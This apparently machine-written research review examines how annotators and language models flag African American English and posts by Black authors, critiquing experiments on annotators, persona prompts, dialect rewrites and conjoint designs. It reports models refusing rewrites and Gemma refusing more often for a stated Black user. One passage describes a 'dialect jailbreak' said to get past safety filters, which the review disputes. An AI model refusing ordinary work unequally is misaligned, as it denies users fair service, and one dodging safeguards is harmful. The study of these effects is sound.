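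How much the cause of a disparity matters legally depends on the law. Under the US Constitution, people who accuse the government of discrimination must show that it chose a policy at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and "not merely 'in spite of'" it. Courts therefore refused to infer discriminatory intent from federal sentencing rules that treated crack cocaine 100 times as severely as powder cocaine, even though the rules heavily affected African Americans. An audit of flag rates would rarely meet that standard by itself. Some American statutes, including the main employment discrimination law, have also allowed claims about a practice's unequal effects without proof of intent. Under such laws, a measured disparity can start a case, and the organisation may then have to justify the practice.

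A difference in how much abuse each group writes would not automatically settle whether the flagging is discriminatory either. Kohler-Hausmann argues that different offence rates defeat a claim of discrimination only for someone who already accepts that the policy is justified given those rates. For example, a platform that flags friendly swearing consistently may still owe its users an explanation for flagging it at all.

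Audits also cover the posts that people actually write. Randomised experiments give good evidence about the posts and annotators they include, but the results may not apply to others. A post rewritten into another dialect may sound unnatural, and an annotator who sees the author's race beside every post may guess the study's purpose. An audit of a live system avoids these problems and includes differences in vocabulary that an experiment may deliberately remove. In the one-word example, researchers who changed only the stated author would correctly find that the annotators ignore identity, but AAE men would still be losing four times as many posts as SAE women.

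## Running experiments on the people and models that label posts

If annotators mistake friendly posts in African American English for hostile ones, telling them about the dialect should change their labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having crowdworkers rate the same tweets under different instructions. Other researchers have since compared annotators by race, gender and beliefs, or told language models to answer as a person of a given race and gender.

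### Telling annotators about dialect and race

To measure the gap they hoped to reduce, Sap and colleagues first trained classifiers on the Davidson and Founta datasets and ran them on tweets by survey participants who had reported their own race, 374 of them African American and 3,184 white. The Davidson classifier gave the "offensive" class an average probability of 20.0% for African American participants' tweets and 13.5% for white participants' tweets. On a different collection of tweets, sorted by dialect, the averages were 38.7% for AAE and 18.5% for white-aligned English. The gap was smaller by race than by dialect, which makes sense because many African Americans post in SAE. Using self-reported race avoids the proxy-label problem for race, but the study did not break the results down by gender.

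The researchers drew 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. They used a separate group of workers for each of three conditions, with five workers rating each tweet. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. The 143 in the dialect-priming condition also saw which dialect an AI system had detected, and read that dialect is a clue to an author's race. The 81 in the race-priming condition read that the author of an AAE tweet was "likely Black/African American". Workers in all three conditions said whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

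| Answers about AAE tweets | Control | Dialect priming | Race priming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend anyone: yes | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Could offend anyone: maybe | 25.1% | 22.7% | 28.4% |
| Offends me: yes | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| Offends me: maybe | 12.5% | 12.8% | 15.0% |

Workers were asked whether an AAE tweet could offend anyone, with "yes" scored as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. The average answer was 0.55 in the control condition and 0.44 in both priming conditions. When workers were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, race priming lowered the average from 0.33 to 0.25. Dialect priming lowered it to about 0.30, but that drop was not statistically significant.

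Every condition used the same tweets, so differences in wording, topic or sampling can't explain these changes, but differences between the workers could. Random assignment would rule out all but chance differences between the groups, yet the paper reports only that each condition had a distinct set of workers. If the researchers posted the conditions as separate tasks and let workers choose, the groups may have differed from the start, though their racial make-up was similar (72% to 77% white).

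The number of workers also limits the precision. Workers in the race-priming condition rated an average of about 83 tweets each, so a few lenient people could lower the group's average. Sap and colleagues used a t-test and do not mention adjusting for this. If workers' averages had a standard deviation of 0.25 (a guess) and everyone rated the same number of tweets, the difference between control and race priming would have a margin of error of about ±0.07. The drop of 0.11 would be well outside that margin, and the drop of 0.08 just outside it.

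Even with random assignment, the experiment would show only the combined effect of everything in the instructions. Both sets of priming instructions told workers that certain words, including the n-word ending in "-a", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. The race-priming instructions included worked examples, one of them a harmless tweet in which a Black author writes "my black ass". The published instructions also warned that workers whose answers were very different from "what we're looking for" might get less work in future. The lower ratings may therefore reflect workers' beliefs about a tweet's author, what they had just been told about AAE vocabulary, or a wish to give the expected answer. A platform that wants fewer wrongful flags may not need to distinguish between these explanations, but the distinction matters for finding out whether annotators react to race.

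The experiment also did not test how people judge an AAE tweet after reading that a white person wrote it, because workers saw either a label that matched the tweet's dialect or no label. The labels never mentioned gender, so the results cannot show whether race priming helps Black men's posts more than Black women's. Thomas Davidson's later conjoint experiment with human participants comes closer to that question because it varied the stated author.

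### What annotators believe

Some annotators may rate AAE harshly because of their attitudes towards Black people. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for this in two studies in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In one, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five in AAE, five with swearing and five with anti-Black content. They then answered questions from the Modern Racism Scale, such as whether they agreed that discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States.

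People who scored higher on the scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). For the AAE posts, scores had a correlation of only 0.089 with racism ratings and no significant correlation with offensiveness ratings. Scores and racism ratings shared 33% of their variation (the squared correlation) for the anti-Black posts, but only 0.8% for the AAE posts. The abstract reports both findings in one sentence, so a reader could easily miss how much weaker the AAE result is.

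In the other study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Its AAE posts could also contain swear words and slurs. People with higher racist-belief scores rated these posts as slightly more offensive, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Politics was a better predictor, with conservatives rating AAE posts as both more offensive and more racist. The difference was largest for posts with the n-word ending in "-a". Sap and colleagues suggest that some conservative annotators may regard any mention of race as racist.

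Neither study found a significant association between annotators' own race or gender and their ratings of AAE. In the larger group of annotators, Black and white people's offensiveness ratings differed by 0.14 standard deviations. With about 83 Black participants, the margin of error is roughly ±0.23, so a modest difference is still possible. The researchers tested race and gender separately and report no test of the combination. Their smaller group included only about 35 Black annotators, so it would have had little chance of revealing a combined effect.

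### Estimating how raters' race and gender combine

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) did estimate the combination in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, using the DICES data. In that dataset, 252 people in the United States and India rated 1,340 conversations between a person and a chatbot. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply on 16 to 24 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and politics. A single "unsafe" answer made the whole rating unsafe, so these ratings cover much more than hate speech.

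In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. Seventy percent of the Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the white raters. The figure was 61% among women and 55% among men. These percentages can't show whether the racial gap was wider among women than among men.

Each person rated about 400 conversations on average, and 60 to 104 people rated each conversation, so the ratings are not independent. A multilevel model handles this by giving every rater and every conversation its own adjustment. In simplified form, the model that Homan and colleagues fitted is

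tendency to answer "unsafe" = race + gender + (race × gender) + other traits + rater adjustment + conversation adjustment.

The predicted answer changes from "safe" to "unsure" and then to "unsafe" as this total rises past two thresholds. The race × gender term is the gender gap (women minus men) among raters of a given race, minus the same gap among white raters, on the model's own scale. The table gives the estimates with 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% chance of containing the true value if the model is right.

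| Raters | Number | Race × gender estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 24 | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
| Black | 30 | −0.29 | −1.02 to 0.45 |
| South Asian | 46 | 0.45 | −0.14 to 1.04 |
| Latine | 36 | −0.03 | −0.67 to 0.63 |
| Indigenous | 10 | 0.13 | −1.08 to 1.33 |

(The paper also gives these estimates as "odds ratios", for example 0.75 for Black women with an interval from 0.36 to 1.57. The name would suit a logistic model, but the researchers describe a probit model, which uses a different scale.)

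Only the East Asian interval excludes zero. East Asian women tended to call fewer conversations unsafe than East Asian men did, while white women tended to call slightly more unsafe than white men did. The full model has seven interaction terms, including two for multiracial and other raters. If the estimates were independent and no interaction existed, at least one interval would still exclude zero about 30% of the time. The interval for Black raters is wide enough to include a large interaction in one direction, a moderate one in the other, or none.

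Homan and colleagues also emphasise South Asian women, for whom they estimate a 94% probability that the interaction is above zero. But many South Asian raters presumably worked in India, and the model has no term for country, so the estimate may reflect a gender gap among raters in India rather than among South Asian raters in general.

Adding the interactions hardly improves the model's predictions. On a standard score for predicting unseen ratings, where higher is better, the model went from −47,374 to −47,349, and in a separate analysis of about 56,000 ratings it went from −26,514 to −26,510. Even these small gains may have little to do with gender, because the researchers added interactions between race and other factors, such as age and education, at the same time.

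Adding more conversations would do little to narrow the intervals, because their width depends mainly on the number of raters in each group. Homan and colleagues recommend recruiting more raters and giving each fewer items if money is short. *Whose View of Safety?* used a similar design for AI-generated images, with a large pool of raters from intersecting demographic groups and many ratings for each of 1,000 prompts.

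### Why rater identity gives only associations

A researcher can randomly assign an annotator's instructions, but not the annotator's race or gender. Groups of raters also differ in politics, age, education and country, and any of these could produce a gap in their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, racist beliefs and conservatism were correlated at 0.70, so it is hard to tell which accounts for the ratings. Politics may also mediate the effect of race or gender, so adjusting for it would not settle what causes the gap.

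Recruitment and screening can also change the gap between groups of raters. Homan and colleagues excluded 31 raters as unreliable. They treated unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one warning sign, but checked each case by hand before removing anyone. If members of a small group notice a harm that most raters miss, screening for disagreement could exclude some of them and make the group's ratings look more like everyone else's.

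Comparisons between groups of raters are still less confounded than comparisons between groups of authors in existing datasets, because the raters judge the same posts. An association between raters' identities and their ratings may also be enough for a practical decision. A platform that wants to know whether hiring more Black women would change its labels needs to know how those women would rate posts, but not why they would rate them that way. Their ratings alone would not show whether the same annotators treat Black women's posts unfairly.

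### Disagreement within the insulted group

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that annotators from the group a slur insults often disagree with one another, so hiring them may not be a reliable way to identify friendly uses. They recruited 21 people through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, three organisations for people who work in AI. The participants labelled texts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or "bitch", with 100 texts for each slur. They could choose which slur to work on because some people, such as Black women, belong to more than one of the groups.

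Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the homophobic slur and 0.21 for "bitch". HateXplain's annotators, whom Mathew and colleagues did not select for their identity, reached 0.46 on a different task. With an alpha of 0.06, two annotators who each answered "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time would disagree on about 47% of the texts, compared with 50% if both were guessing.

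Chance and colleagues also asked participants whether they would report each text if its author belonged to the insulted group, and whether they would if the author did not. Specifying the author hardly improved agreement, with an alpha of 0.18 for authors from the group and 0.15 for outsiders. For the n-word and the homophobic slur, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers people gave when they imagined the author as an outsider. This fits the concern that Perspective treats friendly uses as attacks.

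The study is small, and its participants all came from networks of people interested in AI. They received no training, which may have lowered agreement, and the researchers do not claim that the results apply more widely. The paper also gives two different counts of how many people labelled each slur. Even so, the results complicate the proposal to have AAE speakers relabel disputed posts, because a majority vote among three of them could easily go the other way with three different people. A relabelling study would need many annotators per post and should report how they split as well as the winning label.

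### Language models in the role of annotators

Researchers can't assign an identity to a person, but they can write any identity into a language model's prompt and compare the answers. This is a real experiment, although it measures how the description affects the model's answers, not how people who fit that description would answer.

*Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) had four open models rate 1,500 texts for offensiveness and 1,500 for politeness. Some prompts named an identity, such as "a Black man". Others included one of 300 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, which showed 50 each of Asian men, Asian women, Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Most of the models chose "very offensive" more often when the prompt named a Black identity than when it named another identity, and Gemma3-12B did so by far the most. The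 largest gaps were for Black women in offensiveness and for Black men in politeness. Photographs produced smaller gaps than named identities did.

The prompt asks how a Black man, for example, would *rate* a text, so the experiment varies the rater's identity rather than the author's, even though the abstract describes texts "attributed to" a Black persona. A model that answers "very offensive" is predicting that a Black man would take offence, not penalising a text because a Black man wrote it. The prediction could be a stereotype, but it could also be correct for some texts. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Black participants found anti-Black posts somewhat more offensive than white participants did. The experiment therefore can't show whether these models over-flag posts by Black men or Black women. To test that, the prompt would have to state the author's race and gender and ask for the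 model's own judgement.

The large gaps for Black men and Black women do not establish an interaction, since separate effects of race and gender could add up to gaps that large. Kamruzzaman and Kim used chi-squared tests to compare two groups at a time on one answer category, and such a test can't measure an interaction.

The tests also overstate the amount of data. To match the 300 photographs, the researchers repeated each written identity 50 times with the same 1,500 texts. If the repeats had all given the same answers, each chi-squared value would be 50 times too large. Corrected for this, Gemma's value of 2,205 for the difference between Asian and Black identities in "not polite at all" ratings would fall to 44, which is still much larger than chance would explain. But a value of 4.9, which the paper reports as significant for Asian men and women with Llama3.2, would fall to 0.1, which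 is not significant.

Recognition errors may explain part of the difference between the results for written descriptions and photographs. In a separate check, Llama3.2 correctly identified the race of 76% of the Black people in the photographs, and Llava 79%. Such errors would shrink the measured gaps, as errors in proxy labels do. Recognition errors can't explain the smaller gaps for Gemma, which identified 99% correctly.

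In *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, Draetta, Lo and colleagues found that changing the identity assigned to a model had little or no effect on its labels. They tested five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on posts labeled by the smaller group of annotators in *Annotators with Attitudes*. Their prompts told the model that it was, for example, a Black woman with conservative views. They varied gender, race and politics alone, in pairs and all together, and compared each answer with the label from a human annotator who had those traits. Adding identities did not consistently make the models agree more with the human annotators.

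The two studies' results may differ because Draetta and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no label, which would hide a shift from "moderately offensive" to "very offensive". Their models also had little room to label more posts offensive. Even with no identity in the prompt, Ministral labelled 98.7% of the offensive posts correctly but only 27% of the others, because it called most posts of both kinds offensive. All nine models in the two studies are small and much less capable than those available at the end of 2026, so newer models may respond differently.

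Kamruzzaman and Kim also found that demographic information rarely brought a model's ratings closer to those of human annotators, so the studies agree on this point at least. On this evidence, prompting a model to answer as a Black woman is a poor substitute for asking Black women, who may well disagree with one another.

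## Running experiments that change the dialect of a post

An experimenter can also change the post while keeping the annotators or model the same. In a matched-pair test, a researcher writes each message in both AAE and SAE, has a classifier or a group of annotators judge both versions, and averages the difference in their judgments over many messages. If the two versions mean the same thing, that difference can't come from AAE and SAE writers posting about different things. The researcher also has to decide only once whether each message is harmless, and if it is, a flag on either version is a false positive.

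### Reading the results of a matched-pair test

Suppose a classifier judges both versions of 1,000 harmless messages. The numbers are invented.

| | SAE version flagged | SAE version not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AAE version flagged | 60 | 80 |
| AAE version not flagged | 20 | 840 |

The classifier flags 140 AAE versions and 80 SAE versions, so writing in AAE raises the false positive rate by 6 percentage points. The whole effect comes from the 100 messages whose two versions get different labels. The flip rate is the share of all messages that do this, here 10%.

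A flip rate measures how often changing the dialect changes the classifier's decision, but not in which direction. Suppose a classifier flags 80 of 1,000 messages only in their dialect version and 20 only in their Standard American English (SAE) version. The flip rate is 10%, and it would still be 10% if the two counts were swapped, although the classifier would then be penalising SAE. With 50 flips each way, dialect would have no average effect, even though the wording changed the decision on one message in ten. A study therefore needs to report the average difference as well as the flip rate.

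Pairing also reduces sampling error. The margin of error for the 6-point effect is about ±1.9 points here, but would be about ±2.7 with 1,000 AAE posts and 1,000 unrelated SAE posts flagged at the same rates.

### Three ways to write the other version

The most widely reused pairs come from human translators. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, started with tweets of at least 15 words that the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues had rated at least 99.9% AAE. They paid US crowdworkers to write SAE versions, which produced 2,019 pairs. Native AAE speakers checked 156 of the pairs and judged that 90% had the same intent, while people who switch between the dialects put the figure at 95%. These judgments imply an error rate of 5% to 10%. In the invented example only 10% of the pairs flipped, so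 mistranslations could in principle have caused every flip.

The pairs are also harder to use for abuse detection because Groenwold and colleagues told the translators to replace the n-word but keep other explicit language that isn't specific to AAE. They were studying text generation and sentiment, where this may matter less. In a test of an abuse classifier, many pairs would compare a post containing a word that classifiers often flag with a post without it. Leaving the word in doesn't solve the problem, because it may read as an insult in an otherwise SAE sentence. Researchers using these pairs can at least report results separately for messages with and without the word.

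Rules give the researcher more control. Each rule makes a fixed change to an SAE sentence, such as dropping "is" or turning "anything" into "nothing". The vocabulary hardly changes, so a gap in scores between the two versions must come from the grammar or spelling. But AAE speakers don't use every feature at every opportunity, and a sentence that does can sound like a parody. Rules also leave out most AAE vocabulary. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites earlier evidence that artificial AAE, whether made by rules or a language model, understates the effects of the real dialect.

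A language model can rewrite thousands of posts cheaply, but it may add slang or change the message. In *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024), Llama-3-8B rewrote "I would put it back in after the procedure" as African American speech. It added "fo sho", "ya hear me?" and a new remark about having no time for "no mess". The same model then classified the original as harmless and the rewrite as hateful. In another case, a sentence about wanting to shoot children became a British complaint about "young whippersnappers" who needed a "bashing", and the label changed from hateful to not hateful. Dialect is a poor explanation for that change, since the rewrite no longer mentions shooting.

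### Separating swear words from grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) asked which parts of AAE lead classifiers to flag tweets. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the Founta dataset, and ran both on 50,000 tweets with an AAE share of at least 0.9. They replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning.

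| Training data | Label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Davidson | offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Founta | hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |
| Founta | abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |

With the two labels combined, rewording the tweets cut the flag rate from 98.6% to 66.0% for the Davidson classifier and from 95.7% to 56.5% for the Founta classifier, so swear words clearly have a large effect. The classifiers still flagged the reworded tweets more than twice as often as the full collection, where the rates were 29.4% and 25.3%. Harris and colleagues conclude that the reworded tweets and the full collection were classified similarly, but this is true only of the Founta hateful label.

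Imperfect rewording may explain some of the remaining flags. In a check of 50 tweets, the replacement removed every swear word and kept the meaning in 78%. Some of the new words were hardly neutral, such as "butt" for "ass". Rewording made the label harsher for 166 tweets with the Davidson classifier and 362 with the Founta classifier.

Other replacements changed who the tweet was about. In one example, "bitches" became "people", which removed both the insult and the reference to women. The Founta classifier's label changed from hateful to normal, but the two sentences may have deserved different labels. Researchers who want to study gender with this method would need a replacement such as "women".

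The experiment also didn't include SAE tweets. Swearing would probably raise the flag rate for those too, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap between the dialects comes from swear words. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the swear-word test, reconstructing the method from the original paper because the code was unavailable. They again found fewer flags after rewording, but the size of the drop depended heavily on their list of replacement words.

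To test the role of grammar, Harris and colleagues listed phrases typical of four kinds of AAE construction and compared the tweets that contained them with the full collection. The Davidson classifier labeled between 25.4% and 28.7% of each group offensive, compared with 28.5% overall. They concluded that these constructions have little to do with the classification.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. All 50,000 tweets resemble AAE, so the study compared tweets containing "he be" with other AAE-like tweets, many of which presumably contain AAE features that the list misses. A classifier that penalised the whole dialect equally would give the same result. The smallest group, which includes phrases like "ain't nobody", had only 138 tweets and a margin of error of about ±7 points. Harris and colleagues recommend comparing each construction with its SAE equivalent.

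Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, used statistical controls instead of rewriting posts. The study compared six scoring methods on YouTube and Twitter posts and on two sets of spoken interviews, adjusting for grammar, word categories and meaning. Most methods still showed bias related to AAE expressions. This approach can use natural text, but its results depend on the controls, as with any regression on existing posts.

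### Why a count of flips can mislead

Malik and colleagues began with 3,000 English sentences from Twitter, 4chan and Reddit, 600 of them hateful. For each of five ethnicities, they made an explicit and a dialect version of every sentence, giving 15,000 sentences of each type. The explicit version added a phrase such as "The Indian person said" and left the sentence otherwise unchanged. For the dialect version, Llama-3-8B rewrote the sentence. Four models classified the originals and the new versions as hateful or not hateful, and the table gives the share of decisions that differed from the original.

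| Model | Marker | African American | British | Indian | Jamaican | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | explicit | 24.0% | 12.7% | 22.9% | 18.5% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | dialect | 14.4% | 12.6% | 14.1% | 12.1% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | explicit | 3.7% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | dialect | 10.1% | 12.6% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | explicit | 13.3% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
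| GPT-3.5-turbo | dialect | 20.0% | 20.6% | 20.9% | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | explicit | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | dialect | 8.5% | 10.5% | 10.7% | 7.7% | 10.5% |

With GPT-4-turbo, African American dialect flipped about 256 decisions and British dialect about 314. Taken as a measure of bias, these counts would mean that the model treats British speakers worse. But suppose that 56 of the 256 flips were harmless sentences that became hateful and 200 were hateful sentences that became harmless. The model would wrongly flag 2.3% of the 2,400 harmless sentences and miss a third of the 600 hateful ones. With the two numbers reversed, it would wrongly flag 8.3% of the harmless sentences and miss 9.3% of the hateful ones. AAE speakers would experience these as very different systems. (Both calculations treat the original decisions as correct, which is nearly true of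 GPT-4-turbo, with 99% accuracy.)

The paper is inconsistent about which way the labels moved. According to the introduction, more flips occurred among sentences initially labelled not hateful. According to the results section, GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B mostly kept that label, while most models changed hateful sentences to not hateful. The results section also reports that harmless sentences were more likely to be relabelled hateful with African American or Jamaican markers than with others, and that British, Indian and Singaporean dialects flipped more of the hateful sentences. If so, many of the British flips let hateful sentences through and more of the African American flips wrongly flagged harmless ones, which is the opposite of what the totals suggest.

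Some flips may have nothing to do with dialect. Llama-3-8B refused to rewrite 372 of the 15,000 sentences and instead returned a statement that it could not generate offensive content. Malik and colleagues do not report removing these responses. A classifier would reasonably label a refusal as not hateful, so if the original sentences were hateful, refusals could account for 2.5 of the roughly 9.6 percentage points by which GPT-4-turbo's decisions changed on average. As a control, the same model could paraphrase each sentence without changing its dialect, and the researchers could subtract the flips that paraphrasing alone produces.

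Explicit markers avoid the rewriting problem because the sentence itself stays the same. Llama-3-8B flipped its label almost twice as often for "African-American" as for "British". This is more convincing evidence of a reaction to ethnicity than any of the dialect figures, though the direction of the flips still matters, as does the lack of a neutral control, "The person said".

### A comparison of texts that were not matched

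In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a public classifier trained on comments that Jigsaw released. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for SAE. The paper reports a ratio of 1.8, though these figures give 1.88. For "identity hate" the ratio was 8.8 (0.046 against 0.005).

Ghimire compared 10,000 tweets that the dialect model rated above 80% AAE with another 10,000 that it rated above 80% white-aligned. The discussion section describes AAE users as being silenced more for "saying the exact same thing in a different dialect", but the two sets were not the same texts in different dialects. The paper does include true pairs, such as "She is at the library studying" and "She at the library studying", but these are examples for an interactive teaching tool, and the averages don't include them.

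The benchmark is therefore observational, like the 2019 comparisons, and topic and vocabulary could explain the gap. Swear words and slurs are likely causes. The median AAE score was only about 0.05, so the higher-scoring half of the AAE tweets must have averaged at least 0.5 to bring the overall mean to 0.279. A small penalty on every AAE sentence would not produce that pattern. Ghimire also reports higher false positive rates for AAE at almost every threshold, but acknowledges assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless.

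### Tests of newer models in 2026

The models that Malik and colleagues used date from 2024 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For the toxicity test, Törnberg wrote 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration and used rules to add up to nine AAE features to each. On average, the models labeled the AAE versions toxic 9.1 percentage points more often than the SAE versions, and 18 of the 19 models had a gap in that direction. All 19 also labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points.

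This is the best evidence so far that the dialect penalty persists in newer models. But the models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all tested on the same 20 messages. If the rules made three or four of those messages sound harsher, that flaw could affect every model's results. The original messages were also confrontational, so the gap may be smaller for posts about dinner or the weather.

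Törnberg gave the models ten texts at a time, drawn at random from both dialects, which may have enlarged the gap. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the human-translated tweet pairs from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including rudeness and aggression. The models generally rated the AAE versions less favourably even when given each tweet alone. Showing both versions together widened most gaps and raised DeepSeek-V3's average effect size by 52%. A moderation system that judges one post at a time might therefore show a smaller gap than Törnberg found, and one that ranks a queue of posts might show a larger gap.

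Kondapally and colleagues also show why ratings, like flips, need two measures. Their effect size divides the average difference (SAE minus AAE) by the standard deviation of the differences, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. Their other measure is the average absolute gap. When the models rated tweets separately, LLaMA-3.1-8B had the largest absolute gaps of the three but weak effect sizes on three-quarters of the traits, because its ratings moved a lot in both directions. The absolute measure needs a baseline, because a model that rates identical text 2 once and 3 the next time will have a gap without any dialect bias.

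They then trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version. The results were mixed. When the model rated tweets separately, the gaps widened for rudeness and aggression, the traits closest to abuse.

None of these experiments measured a guard model's decisions. Malik and colleagues tried one, Llama Guard, but gave up because it returned refusals instead of usable labels. The successors to the models Törnberg tested could have larger or smaller dialect gaps.

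### Keeping only pairs that survive translation

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* discards tweets whose translations are doubtful. A Gemini model translated 17,479 real AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE. The audited model then labeled the sentiment of all three versions as positive, negative or neutral. The study kept a tweet only if the original and the back-translated AAE got the same label and native AAE speakers judged the back-translation natural. The final score is the share of the remaining tweets whose AAE and SAE versions got the same label.

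The back-translation is made from the SAE version. If the SAE version had lost something important to the label, the back-translation would probably lack it too, and its label would probably differ from the original's. The naturalness test catches back-translations that have drifted towards SAE.

Gemma-3-27B, the most consistent of the six models, gave 87% of the remaining tweets the same label in both dialects. Llama-3.1-70B did so for 53%. Before the filtering, the figures were 85% and 47%, so bad translations seem to account for only a small part of the disagreement.

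The filter can still miss some errors. A translator might remove a swear word from the SAE version and then put one into the back-translation because it associates AAE with swearing. The two AAE versions would match, but the SAE version would be milder. The filter also removes tweets on which the model's label is unstable, which are probably the borderline cases where dialect could matter most. Like a flip rate, the score doesn't show which dialect gets the more negative label. An abuse study could use the same filter, but it would need to replace the sentiment labels with abuse labels and report how often each dialect's version was the only one flagged.

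The same paper identifies negative concord, as in "ain't nobody", as the strongest trigger of bias. This result comes from a different test, which measured how much more probable a model rated an SAE ending to a tweet than an AAE one. The gap was largest in tweets with syntactic features, especially negative concord, in all six models. A model can give SAE endings higher probability without classifying "ain't nobody" as abusive. Harris and colleagues, whose list of constructions the paper adapted, found no sign that negative concord drew extra flags, but they had too few tweets to tell. Pairs such as "I ain't bothering anybody" and "I ain't bothering nobody" would directly test whether it does.

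### Dialect compared with stated identity

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond to users who state their identity and users who only signal it through dialect. They asked two open models to respond to about 2,200 unfinished sentences on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity but wrote the instruction in AAE, Singaporean English or SAE.

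Gemma-3-12B was the only model that refused. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a prompt from a user who said he was a Black man than one from a user who said he was a white man. Nearly all the refusals were soft, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 soft refusals to the user who said he was a Black man, 116 to the AAE user and 95 to the SAE user who stated no identity.

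Leaving out the biography seems to explain most of the difference between 630 and 116 refusals, since users who wrote in plain SAE and stated no identity got only 95. Haq and Saldías instead call the difference a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety filters. The AAE condition used a single instruction, beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so the result may be specific to that sentence.

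The study measured how the model answered a user, which is a different task from deciding whether to flag the user's post. It also never combined a stated identity with a dialect, so it didn't test whether a model treats AAE differently when told that the writer is Black. Every stated profile was male.

### Whether gendered styles can vary within AAE

The dialect experiments all change how a post sounds, but none systematically changes the gender a reader would perceive. An intersectional test of style would need four versions of each message, masculine and feminine in both AAE and SAE. The main difficulty is keeping the meaning the same across all four.

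Research on African American women's language suggests what a writer might change in a post. In the early 1970s, the anthropologist Claudia Mitchell-Kernan described signifying, in which a speaker makes a point indirectly and leaves the listener to work it out. Her examples included women's conversations. Marcyliena Morgan later criticised linguists for treating the street talk of young men as the most authentic AAE and neglecting how women speak. These styles are not exclusive to women, and many Black women rarely use them.

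Grammar would be fairly easy to vary. Surveys in American cities have often found that women use fewer nonstandard forms than men of the same class, so a feminine version might have fewer AAE features. But readers could equally take the change as a sign of education or formality, and the experiment would then measure the effect of the amount of dialect rather than of gender. Terms of address such as "girl" and "bruh" are also easy to swap, though readers can often infer more from them about the person addressed than about the author.

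Signifying is much harder to add or remove. A woman who tells a late friend "I see you took the scenic route" is complaining and joking at once. Changing this to "You're late" removes the joke, which is how a reader can tell that the post is friendly. Classifiers may well have trouble with this sort of play. Sabadin and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Mock insults are common in drag and could be part of the reason, but a sample of drag queens can't replace a sample of Black women.

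Before using such versions, a researcher could ask AAE speakers to guess each author's gender and to say whether the messages mean the same thing. The researcher would then use only the sets whose messages mean the same thing but lead to different guesses. If hardly any sets passed, gendered style would be too closely tied to the message to test separately. Stating the author's gender next to an unchanged post avoids this problem, but it measures a reaction to the author rather than to their writing style.

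## Running experiments that change the stated author

An experimenter can also keep the text of a post the same and change only the name, photograph or description of its author. Differences in vocabulary and faulty translations then can't explain the result. This is the most direct way to test whether people or models react to an author's perceived race and gender. Malik and colleagues changed a speaker's stated ethnicity but not their gender, and Kamruzzaman and Kim specified both traits but assigned them to the rater. The largest experiment to vary both the author's race and gender uses a conjoint design.

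### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, participants judge cases built from a list of features, such as a post's topic, the slur it contains and its author. A computer picks the value of each feature at random. In the most common form, participants see two cases side by side and choose one, for example the post that more clearly breaks a platform's rules.

Because the computer picks each feature independently, posts by Black men and posts by white women contain each slur about equally often and are compared with the same mix of other posts. A researcher can therefore simply compare how often participants choose each author's posts. The main estimate is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in a post's chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random.

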